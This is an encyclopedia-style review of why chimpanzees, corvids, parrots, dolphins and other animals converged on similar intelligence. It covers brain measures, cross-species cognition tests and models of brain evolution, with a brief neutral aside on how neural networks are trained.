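# Ecological and Social Selection Pressures Behind Convergent Animal Intelligence

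## The big-brained animals and the proposed causes of their intelligence

Convergent animal intelligence is the appearance of similar mental abilities in animals whose common ancestor lacked them. The usual examples are chimpanzees, crows, parrots and dolphins. They have large brains for their size, and researchers credit them with much the same set of abilities, called the convergent cognitive profile: flexible problem solving, self-control, planning, causal inference and keeping track of social partners. A selection pressure is any feature of an animal's life that makes some heritable variants leave more offspring than others, and biologists have argued since the 1950s over which pressures produced these abilities. The main candidates are social life, finding food, handling objects and tools, changeable surroundings, and learning from others. The answer is also relevant to artificial neural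 networks, which acquire their abilities differently.

### Lineages and separation dates

Apes and monkeys are the best studied of these animals, and they count as one lineage because they inherited much of their brain enlargement from shared ancestors. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) dates the human line's split from the New World monkeys to 35 million years ago and from the Old World monkeys to 25 million. Primates are much more distantly related to parrots and corvids (crows, ravens, jays, magpies and their relatives). The review's text dates the last common ancestor of birds and primates to over 300 million years ago, although its family tree shows roughly 296 million. The tree also places the split between parrots and corvids at about 96 million years ago. Many genetic studies put this split later and make parrots the closest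 living relatives of the perching birds, the order that includes crows. Crows and parrots may therefore have inherited some of the basis for their intelligence from a common ancestor, which makes them a weaker case of independent evolution than crows and apes.

Toothed whales (dolphins, porpoises, sperm whales and others), elephants and spotted hyenas are placental mammals, like primates. By most estimates, their lineages split from the primate lineage about 90 to 100 million years ago. Cephalopods, the molluscs that include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, are much more distant relatives. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had at most a rudimentary brain.

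Birds have many abilities that resemble those of other big-brained animals. Miller and colleagues cite experiments in which Eurasian jays and California scrub-jays planned for the future, grey parrots formed abstract concepts, and scrub-jays kept track of who was watching when they hid food. New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild. Direct tests on many species are needed to determine whether such results show the same ability in a crow and a chimpanzee.

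Large brains that evolved independently give biologists something close to a repeated experiment. Chimpanzees and bonobos have large brains, live in groups and eat fruit, but they inherited all three traits from a recent common ancestor. They therefore count as one observation, which cannot show whether group life or fruit contributed to the large brain. If large brains arose separately in primates, whales and crows, each origin is a separate observation, and a pressure present in every case is a more likely cause than one present in only some. Lineages that faced the same pressure but kept small brains are evidence against that cause.

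Dunbar (1998) points out in *The Social Brain Hypothesis* that plotting closely related species as separate points inflates the sample because it ignores their shared descent. Phylogenetic comparative methods are statistical tests that correct for this. Researchers can use one of them, independent contrasts, to compare the two branches at each fork of the family tree and test whether, for example, the branch that evolved larger groups also evolved a larger brain.

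Statistics cannot remove one weakness of the design, which is that there are only a handful of origins to compare and the big-brained lineages tend to share several of the suspected causes. Corvids and parrots are mostly omnivores that face swings in their food supply, some of them dig out hidden food, and many live in groups. Miller and colleagues say that the few birds tested for self-control have such similar ways of life that the effect of any one factor is hard to judge. They also include the cause in their definition of convergence, describing it as social and ecological pressures producing similar traits in distantly related species. It is safer to define convergence as the independent evolution of similar traits and leave open what produced them.

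### Three ways to measure a brain

Most tests of these ideas use brain measurements as a proxy for intelligence. Absolute brain size is the brain's mass or volume. Relative brain size compares the brain's size with the size expected for an animal of that body size. Neuron number is the count of nerve cells in the whole brain or in a part such as the cerebral cortex.

The best-known relative measure is the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which Harry Jerison devised. His reasoning, as Dunbar reports it, was that a bigger body needs more brain merely to run its physiological machinery, so that what matters is the capacity left over. For mammals, with both masses in grams, the formula is:

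EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

The denominator is the brain mass expected of a typical mammal of the same body mass, so an EQ of 1 is average. For a 64 kg person with a 1,350 g brain, the cube root of body mass in grams (64,000) is 40, and 40 squared is 1,600. Multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of 192 g, and dividing 1,350 by 192 gives an EQ of about 7.0. For a 50 kg chimpanzee with a 380 g brain, the body term is about 1,357, the expected brain mass is 163 g and the EQ is 2.3.

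Absolute brain size and EQ can rank the same animals in opposite orders. A gorilla's brain is about five times as heavy as a rhesus macaque's, yet typical published EQs are 1.4 for the gorilla and 2.1 for the macaque. An elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a human's, but its EQ is around 2. Hyenas have an EQ of about 0.9, slightly below the average mammal. The spotted hyena appears in this literature more because of its monkey-like societies than because of its brain.

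Dunbar objects that the quotient depends on body size, which can change quickly while brain size stays the same. Marmosets and tamarins shrank, and baboons and their relatives may have grown larger when they moved into open country with more predators. An animal that doubles its body mass and keeps the same brain loses more than a third of its EQ. Dunbar also takes an argument for absolute brain size from the primatologist Richard Byrne, that ten per cent more capacity is worth much less in a small computer than in a large one.

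Ranking species by neuron count can change the order again, because the number of neurons in a gram of brain tissue varies among species. Bird neurons are generally small and tightly packed, so a crow's brain holds more of them than its weight suggests. Jerison's constants also come from mammals, so an EQ calculated with them means little for a raven. Neuron rankings also depend on whether one counts the whole brain or only the cortex, since most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and comparatively few are in the cortex.

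Dunbar's preferred measure is the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex (the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The neocortex makes up 50 to 80 per cent of a primate's brain and accounts for most of the brain's enlargement. It is about the size of the medulla, a part of the brainstem, in insect-eating mammals, and 20 to 50 times the size of the medulla in monkeys and apes. But Dunbar says he keeps the ratio because it best predicts group size, and choosing a measure because it fits the favoured hypothesis is a poor way to test that hypothesis. He reports nearly identical results with other measures, and if that holds up, the choice is less worrying. According to Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, how closely any of these measures tracks what an animal can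 do is still highly contentious.

### Five proposed selection pressures

Brain tissue needs a lot of energy; the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Dunbar therefore argues that large brains will not evolve merely because they can. He uses this argument against two older kinds of explanation, which treat a large brain as a by-product of a large body or of a mother having spare energy during pregnancy. Such explanations may correctly describe what a lineage has to overcome before it can evolve a larger brain, but they don't identify the benefit that justified the extra energy use. Each of the following hypotheses proposes such a benefit.

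The **social intelligence** hypothesis is that competing, cooperating and keeping relationships with group members selected for cognition. Ashton and colleagues trace it to early papers by Chance and Mead and by Alison Jolly. Jolly studied lemurs in Madagascar and noticed that they handle objects poorly but manage their social lives about as skilfully as monkeys do. According to The Scientist's *Esteemed Primatologist Dies*, she proposed in 1966 that social behaviour had been as important as tool making and hunting to the development of primate intelligence.

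Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, asked why apes can solve laboratory problems when nothing in their wild lives seems to require such ability. He had watched gorillas in the Virunga mountains for two months and thought their lives were by far the simplest in the forest. Chimpanzees fishing for termites seemed to him to rely on trial and error or copying, without needing to reason. He concluded that the hard problems come from companions. A social partner reacts, as a chess opponent does, so an animal has to look ahead through possible moves and replies. Because the opponents belong to the same breeding population, any heritable gain in outwitting them spreads and raises the standard for the next generation. Humphrey called this a "ratchet" and expected it to stop when settling social disputes took more time than the animals could spare.

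Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the competitive side of the idea in the 1980s under the name Machiavellian intelligence, with deception and alliances as the main evidence. Dunbar then made it quantitatively testable as the social brain hypothesis. Its distinguishing prediction is that species in larger groups have a larger neocortex, whatever they eat and however far they range. The scope of that prediction has shifted. Dunbar (2024), in *The social brain hypothesis*, claims an extremely robust relationship between group size and neocortex size in primates, hoofed mammals, carnivores, bats, whales and birds. But *The social brain hypothesis and its implications for social evolution*, also by Dunbar, cites analyses in which the hypothesis takes a very different form outside monkeys and apes. In birds, other researchers have linked large brains to long-term pair bonds. The hypothesis becomes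 harder to refute if the social pressure can be group size in one lineage and a pair bond in another.

The ecological intelligence hypothesis is that the need to find, remember and reach food selected for cognition. Humphrey's argument works only if the practical problems of living in the wild are fairly easy, and Katharine Milton's fieldwork cast doubt on that. Milton began following howler monkeys in Panama in 1974. In *Diet and Primate Evolution*, published in Scientific American, she describes how they passed over leaves that looked edible and went out of their way for particular foods. Tropical plants defend themselves with toxins and indigestible fibre, trees of one species stand far apart, and fruit is seasonal.

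Milton compared howler monkeys with spider monkeys, which are about the same size and live in the same forest. Howlers can live on leaves for months. They keep food in the gut for about 20 hours, long enough for bacteria to ferment the fibre. Spider monkeys pass food in about four hours and depend on ripe fruit. They often visit five, ten or more fruiting trees a day, while howlers visit one or two. The spider monkey's brain weighs about twice as much as the howler's. *Distribution Patterns of Tropical Plant Foods as an Evolutionary Stimulus* (Milton, 1981) is the standard statement of the hypothesis.

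*Primates, brains and ecology* (Clutton-Brock and Harvey, 1980) had by then reported the same pattern across many species. Within primate families, leaf-eaters have comparatively smaller brains than fruit-eaters, and brain size also varies with the size of the home range. *Brain size and ecology in small mammals and primates* (Harvey, Clutton-Brock and Mace, 1980) reported links with diet and foraging in small mammals too. Unlike the social hypothesis, this one predicts that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same body size even when their groups are equally large.

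Milton's comparison of two monkeys cannot show whether diet or social life favoured larger brains. Spider monkeys search for fruit in small parties whose membership keeps changing, and Milton suggests that a larger brain helped them recognise members of their own social unit and understand calls about food. Dunbar suggests that a rich diet, such as one of fruit, may supply the energy for a large brain without being the reason it evolved.

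**Technical intelligence.** In the late 1970s, Sue Taylor Parker and Kathleen Gibson proposed the extractive foraging hypothesis, which holds that getting at hidden food selected for cognition. Much of the best food in a forest is hidden inside shells, husks, wood or termite mounds, so an animal has to know it is there and work out how to reach it. The broader technical intelligence hypothesis adds object handling and tool use as selection pressures. Byrne, who had helped develop the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, later argued for a version of the technical hypothesis to explain how apes differ from monkeys. His evidence included the several steps mountain gorillas take to prepare stinging nettles and other plants that are difficult to eat, although Humphrey had considered gorillas' feeding undemanding.

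The extractive foraging hypothesis predicts that species which extract their food have larger brains than species whose food is equally scattered but in plain view. Dunbar tested this using Gibson's four grades of primate diet and found no support. But he admits that no objective measure of extractiveness exists, and his category ranges from taking fruit out of its case to hunting prey that hides. Such a broad category could easily conceal a real effect. Parker (2015) disputes Dunbar's account of the hypothesis in *Re-evaluating the extractive foraging hypothesis*. Dunbar's other objection is harder to answer. Nut-cracking and termite-fishing may explain a few clever species, but ordinary leaf-eating monkeys also have larger brains than most mammals. Milton, defending food-based explanations in general, replies that even leaf-eating primates are choosy and pick very young leaves or the low-fibre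 tips of older ones.

**The cognitive buffer.** John Allman and Daniel Sol are most closely associated with the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that the benefits of large brains outweighed their drawbacks because flexible behaviour keeps animals alive when conditions change. Ashton and colleagues single out two kinds of change, unpredictable food and seasonal variation. They also count Milton's spider monkeys as evidence for the buffer, although the same observation can support the idea that large brains helped animals remember fruit trees. Such memory is useful when trees bear again in the same places, whereas a buffer is useful when the old food fails and the animal must find something else to eat. The hypothesis therefore predicts larger brains in more variable places, for solitary and social species alike, and better survival among large-brained animals that arrive somewhere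 new. Studies of birds give some support to the second prediction. Ashton and colleagues cite work in which species with larger brains for their size more often established themselves in unfamiliar environments.

**Cultural intelligence.** Whiten and Carel van Schaik proposed that opportunities to learn from others selected for better learning in general, and so for larger brains. An animal that can learn valuable skills from its elders gains more from each improvement in its ability to learn, and the improved ability also helps it with problems its elders never solved. In an earlier paper, *The conditions for tool use in primates*, van Schaik and colleagues examined why so few wild primates use tools. In their model, tool use requires a suitable feeding niche, manipulative skill and some intelligence, and social conditions help spread the skill once an animal has invented it.

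Humphrey had come close to this idea when he described primate society as a "polytechnic school" in which a long childhood leaves the young free to experiment and older animals serve as models to copy. But he concluded nearly the opposite, that techniques learned from others can take the place of intelligence, so that the tool-using chimpanzees of Gombe in Tanzania might need less inventiveness than the baboons living beside them. The cultural hypothesis predicts that such chimpanzees should be the better learners, and that access to skilled and tolerant adults matters more than the number of companions. An orangutan that grows up with almost nobody except its mother, but stays with her for years, is a natural test.

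Intelligence may have more than one of the proposed causes. Bugnyar (2023), in *Why are ravens smart?*, treats cultural intelligence as one variety of social intelligence, alongside versions that stress competition or cooperation, and argues that social and foraging pressures are linked in ravens. Ravens feed on carcasses that turn up unpredictably and that other ravens or predators often defend. A young raven without a territory calls others to the food and gets access as part of a crowd. It then has to deal with the crowd's dominance hierarchy and a membership that changes from week to week. If raven brains correlated with either unpredictable food or a complex social life, it would therefore be hard to attribute the correlation to that factor alone.

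### Training in place of natural selection

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Its training objective is the numerical quantity that training adjusts those parameters to improve. For a language model in the first stage of training, the usual objective is to give a high probability to whatever word, or piece of a word, actually comes next in a text. The standard way of adjusting the parameters is gradient descent. A program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes a single number for its error, L. It then works out, for each parameter θ, how much L would rise or fall if θ changed slightly, and moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

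new θ = old θ − η × (∂L/∂θ)

The fraction ∂L/∂θ is the slope of the error with respect to that parameter, and η sets the length of the step. The program repeats this many times. Natural selection works on whole organisms and has no such slopes to follow. Variants arise by chance and then leave more or fewer descendants. The standard of success is reproduction, whereas engineers choose the standard for a network. Neither process specifies in advance how an improvement should come about, so either can produce an ability that nobody asked for.

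A language model in that first stage of training does not have to compete for rank, find food or survive a bad winter, although much of the text it learns from was written by people, who have faced all of these problems. If social life, foraging, tool use, changeable conditions or culture produced the abilities that apes, crows and dolphins appear to share, what follows for systems trained without these pressures?

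## Tests of the same abilities in many species

Researchers have compared the abilities of distantly related animals in two ways. Some give a few species many tasks, which shows what each species does well and badly. Others give dozens of species one or two simple tasks, which provides enough data to test whether brain size, diet or group size predicts the scores.

### Children, apes and ravens

The best-known series of tests is the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Esther Herrmann and colleagues designed it to compare human children with apes, and in 2007 they published results for 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Its physical tasks cover space, quantity and causality. In one spatial task, the experimenter hides food under one of three cups and then swaps the cups. In one causal task, the experimenter shakes an empty cup, and the animal can infer from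 the silence that the food is in the other cup. The social tasks cover communication, social learning and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others see, know or want. For example, a person tries and fails to open one of two cups, and the animal has to realise that it should choose that cup.

Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) recount in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* that the children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children outperformed both ape species on the social ones. Herrmann's team concluded that children of this age already have specialised social skills for taking part in cultural groups, and that a general advantage in memory or learning could not explain the result. A later reanalysis of the chimpanzee and child data found a separate factor for spatial tasks and did not support the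 division into physical and social abilities.

Pika's team adapted the battery for ravens, which chose by pecking or by pointing the beak through wire mesh. The researchers took eight chicks from their captive parents at three weeks old, raised them by hand and tested them at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months. One bird stopped taking part during the second round. The ravens scored about as well as Herrmann's chimpanzees and orangutans on quantity and theory of mind, slightly worse on causality and communication, and clearly worse on the spatial tasks. In the team's statistical model, a chimpanzee's odds of choosing correctly in a spatial task were about 4.5 times a raven's, and an orangutan's were about 2.5 times a raven's. In causal tasks the chimpanzee's odds were about 1.5 times the raven's, but the margin of error included equal odds.

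A low spatial score is odd for a bird that hides food in many places and finds it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food. They also report that the birds' scores did not change between 4 and 16 months, and conclude that ravens have their full abilities at four months. But one person did most of the testing in the first two rounds and another in the last two, so an effect of age is hard to separate from an effect of the tester.

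The comparison with apes included only eight ravens, four pairs of siblings, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the species. The ravens' upbringing may also have affected their scores, because the two people who raised the birds also tested them. Another team gave the battery to four parrot species, using testers who had not raised the birds, and the parrots performed at chance level on all the scales. Parrots do well in many other experiments, so Pika and colleagues suspect that hand-raising, training and the bond with the tester affect scores. If they are right, some of the difference between ravens and parrots comes from how people treated the birds, and the same could be true of the similarity between ravens and apes.

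Results from monkeys give another reason to doubt the battery. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 long-tailed macaques and olive baboons, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's. The monkeys performed largely as well as the apes, and chimpanzees did better than macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use. A raven that matches a chimpanzee on most of the battery therefore also matches a macaque. This is still impressive for a bird, but it cannot show that ravens share whatever distinguishes apes from monkeys.

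### Self-control in 36 species

In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues published a comparison of 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes both tasks. In the A-not-B task, the animal learns that food is always in one place. The experimenter then moves the food to a new place while the animal watches, and the animal makes an error if it searches the old one. *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014), a press release from the University of California, Berkeley, reports that squirrels and gerbils tended to make this error, going back to the original cup.

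In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube through its open ends. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one. The animal can now see the food, but bumps into the wall if it reaches straight for it. To get the food, it must hold back and go round to an open end.

Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success across the species, ahead of relative brain size. Among primates, species with a more varied diet also did better, but species in larger groups did not. MacLean's team took this as evidence that diet had contributed to the evolution of self-control. The result counts against the social brain hypothesis, at least for self-control, but does not single out one ecological explanation. A varied diet could select for animals that can drop an old habit when food moves, or animals that can already do so could be the ones that add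 new foods.

Later bird studies weakened the link with absolute brain size. MacLean's sample consisted mostly of primates and other mammals, and other researchers then gave the cylinder task to more birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation despite smaller brains* reports that these three species did about as well as apes, whose brains are far larger. The dense packing of neurons in bird brains might explain this, but *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports good results in the great tit, whose brain is much smaller than a raven's. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* reports poor results in parrots, although they have much larger brains than great tits and can wait a long time for a better reward.

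Such results raise the question of what the two tasks measure. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of MacLean's dataset but denies that it shows how self-control evolved. Many researchers use that term only for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later, and neither task offers that choice. An animal that reaches at the side of a clear tube gets nothing, so it only has to stop an unproductive movement, an ability known as motor self-regulation.

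Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025) reviewed 143 papers for *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*. Inhibitory control means overriding an impulse or a learned habit to reach a better goal. Researchers used to treat it as one general ability, but many now regard it as several separate abilities, partly because an animal's result on one task often fails to predict its result on another. Loyant and colleagues conclude that the common tests often lack validity (they may not measure what they are meant to) and reliability (they may give inconsistent results). The most popular test, the cylinder task, appears in nearly a third of the papers. Only 4 per cent of the papers tested animals' restraint in the presence of a social partner, so researchers have largely neglected the situation in which group life would make restraint most useful.

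An animal can fail the A-not-B task for reasons unrelated to impulse control. A human hand moves the food, and an animal that does not follow the hand will not know where the food went. In a 2016 experiment, Sarah Jelbert and colleagues trained New Caledonian crows to track a moving hand, and the crows then did better in the task. The training cannot have enlarged their brains, so something other than brain size must have limited their earlier performance.

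Dunbar and Shultz (2025) reanalysed several datasets, including MacLean's, in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*. They first examined five inhibition tasks that an earlier team had given to the same seven species of monkeys and apes. Scores on the A-not-B task grouped with willingness to wait for a larger reward, while scores on the other three tasks, two of which involved transparent barriers, formed a second group. If the cylinder task belongs with the barrier tasks, which it resembles, then MacLean's two tests measured different abilities. Seven species are too few to settle this, but the split is consistent with the doubts in Loyant's review.

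Dunbar and Shultz also reach the opposite conclusion to MacLean's about group life. They argue that primates need self-control to keep a group together, since an animal must sometimes stop eating because the others want to move on. They use group size and the distance a group travels in a day as signs of this need. Their case for a social function depends heavily on treating daily travel as a social measure, though many researchers would regard it as a measure of foraging. They defend their choice with data from baboons, whose groups split up more often when they are large and when they travel far. They did not correct for shared descent, on the grounds that earlier analyses had found that doing so made no difference.

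The same paper reports that only monkeys and apes beat chance in the A-not-B task, which would rule out convergence with birds. Evidence from corvids casts doubt on that as a general rule. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Young magpies, ravens, carrion crows, jackdaws and Eurasian jays all progressed to tests harder than A-not-B. The samples were small, from five to 19 birds, but success in several species is difficult to dismiss. The birds in MacLean's dataset may have been unrepresentative of birds in general.

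### Close relatives with different social lives

Comparing close relatives avoids many of these problems, because the animals have similar bodies and senses and can take the same test. Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025) compared Barbary and rhesus macaques in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*. The two species have brains of similar size and live in similar groups, with males and females together and rank passing from mother to daughter. But rhesus macaques have steep hierarchies and fight more fiercely, while Barbary macaques are more tolerant and form more coalitions. Rhesus macaques should do better if competition drives social cognition, and Barbary macaques should do better if cooperation drives it.

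The team tested 40 male Barbary macaques in an English wildlife park and 60 male rhesus macaques on an island off Puerto Rico. All lived in social groups with room to roam. The first test measured whether a monkey looked up when a person did. The other two relied on monkeys looking longer at events they do not expect. In the knowledge test, a person watched a piece of fruit move into one box and then reached into either that box or an empty one. In the goal test, a person reached for one of two objects, the objects changed places, and the person then reached for either the same object or the other one.

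Neither rhesus nor Barbary macaques did better on any of the three tests. Rhesus macaques were readier to approach an unfamiliar object, and individual Barbary macaques were more likely to do well across all the social tests. Schwob and colleagues conclude that the same social skills may be useful in both kinds of society, for outwitting rivals in one and coordinating with partners in the other. Both species may also have inherited these skills from a common ancestor, and later changes in social style may have had little effect on them. The experiment compared only two species and did not vary group size, so it does not test Dunbar's main prediction. Social style may affect some abilities more than others, since another comparison is titled *Tolerant macaque species are less impulsive and reactive*.

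Among birds, similar comparisons have given the social hypothesis more support. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, cite work on pinyon jays, which live in flocks of up to 500. These birds outperformed western scrub-jays, which live in small family groups, at transitive inference (working out that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C). They also adapted better than scrub-jays and Clark's nutcrackers when the rewarded colour or location changed. Ecology also matters, since corvids that store food did better on a spatial task than those that do not, while the two groups performed similarly on a colour task. This suggests that a selection pressure can improve the ability it requires without raising general intelligence.

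### Whether the same behaviour means the same ability

In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed the null hypothesis that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence. He argued that they all learn by association, linking events with each other and actions with their results. Any differences in their scores come from what he called contextual variables, such as eyesight, motivation or how well the apparatus suits the animal's body. If he was right, apes and crows have no special abilities for a selection pressure to explain. The hypothesis is hard to refute because an experimenter can seldom be sure why an animal failed. For instance, apes did far better at avoiding a trap in a tube when they could use a tool to pull food towards them instead of pushing it away.

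Bastos and Taylor answer Macphail by comparing how closely species are related. If scores differed only because a test suited some species better than others, they should differ more between distant relatives, whose senses and bodies are less alike. Instead, great apes, corvids and parrots all pass some tests that closer relatives of each group fail. One such test is invisible displacement, in which the experimenter hides food in a container, moves the container behind a screen and then shows that the container is empty. Apes, corvids and parrots look behind the screen, while four lemur species and ring doves fail. The lemurs succeed when they can see the food move, so they evidently understand the general procedure.

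The pattern is less clear in other tests. Several apes, corvids and parrots can reason by exclusion, choosing the second of two cups after seeing that the first is empty, but so can some capuchin monkeys. In tests where the experimenter swaps cups with food under one of them, Bastos and Taylor find conclusive success only in primates and parrots. Pika's ravens did badly on the scale that includes this task. Bastos and Taylor also warn that researchers may leave failures unpublished because they are hard to interpret, which could exaggerate or understate the contrast with less-studied species. Even so, the invisible displacement results are hard for Macphail to explain, because he would need a contextual variable that helps crows and chimpanzees but hinders doves and lemurs.

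Barton and Barrett (2025) raise a different objection in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*. They accept that distant relatives can evolve similar behaviour, but deny that this shows a shared mental capacity, because they think cognition cannot be separated from perception and action. Visual signals spread through much of the primate cortex, including areas involved in attention, working memory and number, and Barton and Barrett see no principled place to draw a line between vision and thought. They argue that most comparative psychologists instead treat cognition as the handling of internal representations, with the senses supplying information and the muscles carrying out decisions. On that view, an ape and an octopus could run the same mental process in different bodies, and researchers could adjust a test for hands or tentacles to measure it.

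Barton and Barrett's most telling example is that a human baby who fails the A-not-B task may pass if an experimenter puts weights on its arms at a certain point in the test, or stands it up instead of sitting it down. These changes should make no difference if the task measured only a mental representation of the hidden object. In another experiment, three primate species' ability to predict the outcome of sleight-of-hand tricks depended on how opposable their thumbs were. Barton and Barrett conclude that biologists should study how each lineage senses and moves, instead of ranking species by human abilities such as planning or self-control. In their introduction to the journal issue *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, Leadbeater and Thornton (2025) largely agree and also reject a sharp division between social and ecological intelligence.

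Defenders of convergence have long acknowledged that the animals' brains differ. In *The mentality of crows* (2004), Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued that corvids and apes share causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and planning. Their evidence was that these abilities appear together and work outside the situations in which they evolved. Rooks, for example, do not use tools in the wild but can in captivity. Birds lack the layered cortex of mammals, but their forebrains have comparable connections and very large numbers of neurons. Onur Güntürkün and Thomas Bugnyar therefore argued in *Cognition without Cortex* (2016) that complex cognition does not require a layered cortex, and that birds and mammals reached similar abilities with different brain structures.

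This reply shows that a difference in brain structure does not rule out a shared ability. It cannot show that a crow and an ape solve a given problem in the same way. To test that, Bastos and Taylor recommend comparing errors and limits as well as successes. In experiments on probability, for example, an animal chose between two hidden tokens, each drawn from a different jar of rewarding and unrewarding tokens. An animal can often choose well by avoiding the jar with more unrewarding tokens, so the experimenters also used jars for which that rule gives the wrong answer. Capuchin monkeys appeared to follow the rule, while great apes and kea, a New Zealand parrot, compared the proportions. This is better evidence of a shared ability than equal scores on a battery of tests, because it excludes a specific alternative explanation. Few of the abilities in the convergent cognitive profile have been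 tested this way in apes, corvids and parrots alike.

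## Mathematical models of when a larger brain pays

Mathematical models examine how the benefits of a large brain could outweigh its energy use, whereas test scores show only what animals can do with such a brain. The modeller specifies the benefits and drawbacks of different brain sizes, then calculates the size at which an animal would leave the most offspring. Such a model can show that a proposed selection pressure would be enough to enlarge brains under the stated assumptions, but not that the pressure acted on any real lineage.

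### Costs and returns

The formula below is a simplified illustration and does not come from a published study. Let b be brain size, r the return on knowledge, c the cost of each unit of brain, and W the animal's fitness, or success in leaving offspring:

W(b) = r(1 − e^(−b)) − cb

The first term is the benefit. It climbs quickly while the brain is small and then levels off towards r, as it would if animals learned the most useful things first. The second term is the cost, which rises steadily. A slightly larger brain pays as long as the extra benefit, re^(−b), exceeds the extra cost, c. The two are equal at the best brain size, b*:

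b* = ln(r/c)

With r = 8 and c = 1, the best size is ln 8, or about 2.08. Doubling the return r to 16 raises it by a third, to ln 16, or about 2.77. Halving c while leaving r at 8 has the same effect, because only the ratio r/c matters. Researchers therefore cannot tell from brain size alone whether a lineage gained more from knowledge or found an easier way to feed its brain. Dunbar's objection about rich diets was of this kind.

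The return may come from remembering fruit trees, outwitting rivals or copying a skilled parent, but the formula is the same for each, so two lineages can evolve equally large brains under different pressures. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* similarly argues that any skill animals learn from each other can favour larger brains if it is mentally demanding, learners copy it accurately and it helps them reproduce.

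A fixed r leaves out Humphrey's main idea, that the value of a given brain depends on how clever others are. Published models let the return vary with the knowledge or skill of other animals, and they reach different conclusions partly because they do this in different ways.

### The cultural brain model

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, modelled brains as stores of adaptive knowledge, which can be about anything, including food, predators, tools and ways of deceiving a rival. They assumed that larger brains are a disadvantage in some ways, because they need more calories, take longer to develop and are harder to give birth to. They also assumed that larger brains can hold more adaptive knowledge, and that animals with more of this knowledge have more offspring or are less likely to die before breeding.

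Each animal in the model has a brain size, b, and an amount of adaptive knowledge, a, which cannot exceed b. Its reliance on social learning, s, is the probability that it learns from others instead of by itself. Animals inherit b and s from their parent, with occasional mutations, but have to acquire knowledge during their own lives. The team first solved a simpler version mathematically and then ran a simulation in which group size could also change. Most runs began with 50 groups of ten animals that had small brains, no knowledge and no tendency to learn from others.

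A newborn learns either from its parent or alone (asocial learning). An animal learning alone acquires, on average, a fixed fraction of what its brain can hold. An animal learning socially acquires, on average, a fraction τ, the transmission fidelity, of what its teacher knows. If a parent has 40 units of knowledge and τ is 0.9, its offspring will have 36 on average and its grandchildren about 32. Copying alone would gradually lose the knowledge. But the amount learned varies randomly, so some learners know more than their teachers, and the next generation can preserve the gain by choosing them as teachers.

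A second round of learning follows, in which an animal can learn alone again or copy an adult other than its parent. The tendency to copy other adults evolves too, as does the ability to pick out the most knowledgeable ones. One animal in ten then moves to another group. Finally, each animal either dies or survives to breed, with a risk of death of:

(b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

The first part is the risk of death that comes with having a brain, which rises faster than brain size. The second part is how much knowledge reduces that risk, and λ sets the strength of this effect. An animal with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25 per cent risk of dying. Filling the brain with knowledge lowers the risk to about 9 per cent if λ is 1, and half as much knowledge has the same effect if λ is 2.

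Muthukrishna and colleagues call λ the richness of the ecology, because a little knowledge yields many calories in a rich environment. But they also say that λ covers anything that changes how much knowledge improves survival. So despite its name, λ, like r in the illustration, does not distinguish between social and ecological pressures.

After 200,000 generations, most parameter settings had produced animals that learned mainly by themselves. Their brains could still become large where knowledge was very beneficial. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) call this outcome the Asocial Brain Hypothesis. They argue that trial and error is slow because an animal has to search through many possible actions. Without a stock of group knowledge to learn from, a long youth isn't worthwhile, so the animal has to start using what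 it knows early. The complexity of its surroundings and the calories available there are then the main limits on brain size.

In the second, cultural outcome, animals rely mainly on learning from others. This requires high transmission fidelity and enough existing knowledge to copy, so social learners do badly in a population where nobody knows much. Once asocial learners have built up a stock of knowledge, social learners can spread by copying it instead of working it out themselves. Brains shrink as social learners take over, then grow again as shared knowledge increases.

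In the third outcome, cumulative culture, a population knows more than its members could discover alone. Muthukrishna and colleagues count a run as cumulative if an average animal would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the population's mean knowledge through asocial learning. Greater knowledge then favours larger brains and better copying, which allow more knowledge to build up. If the first animals are asocial learners, this happens only when τ is close to 1, but if they are already social learners, it happens under many conditions once τ is above 0.85. Cumulative culture is also more likely if the ancestors were good at learning alone, knowledge brings large benefits and the best-informed animals have only slightly more offspring than the rest. When a few animals do most of the breeding, populations lose variation, get stuck with asocial learning and often die out.

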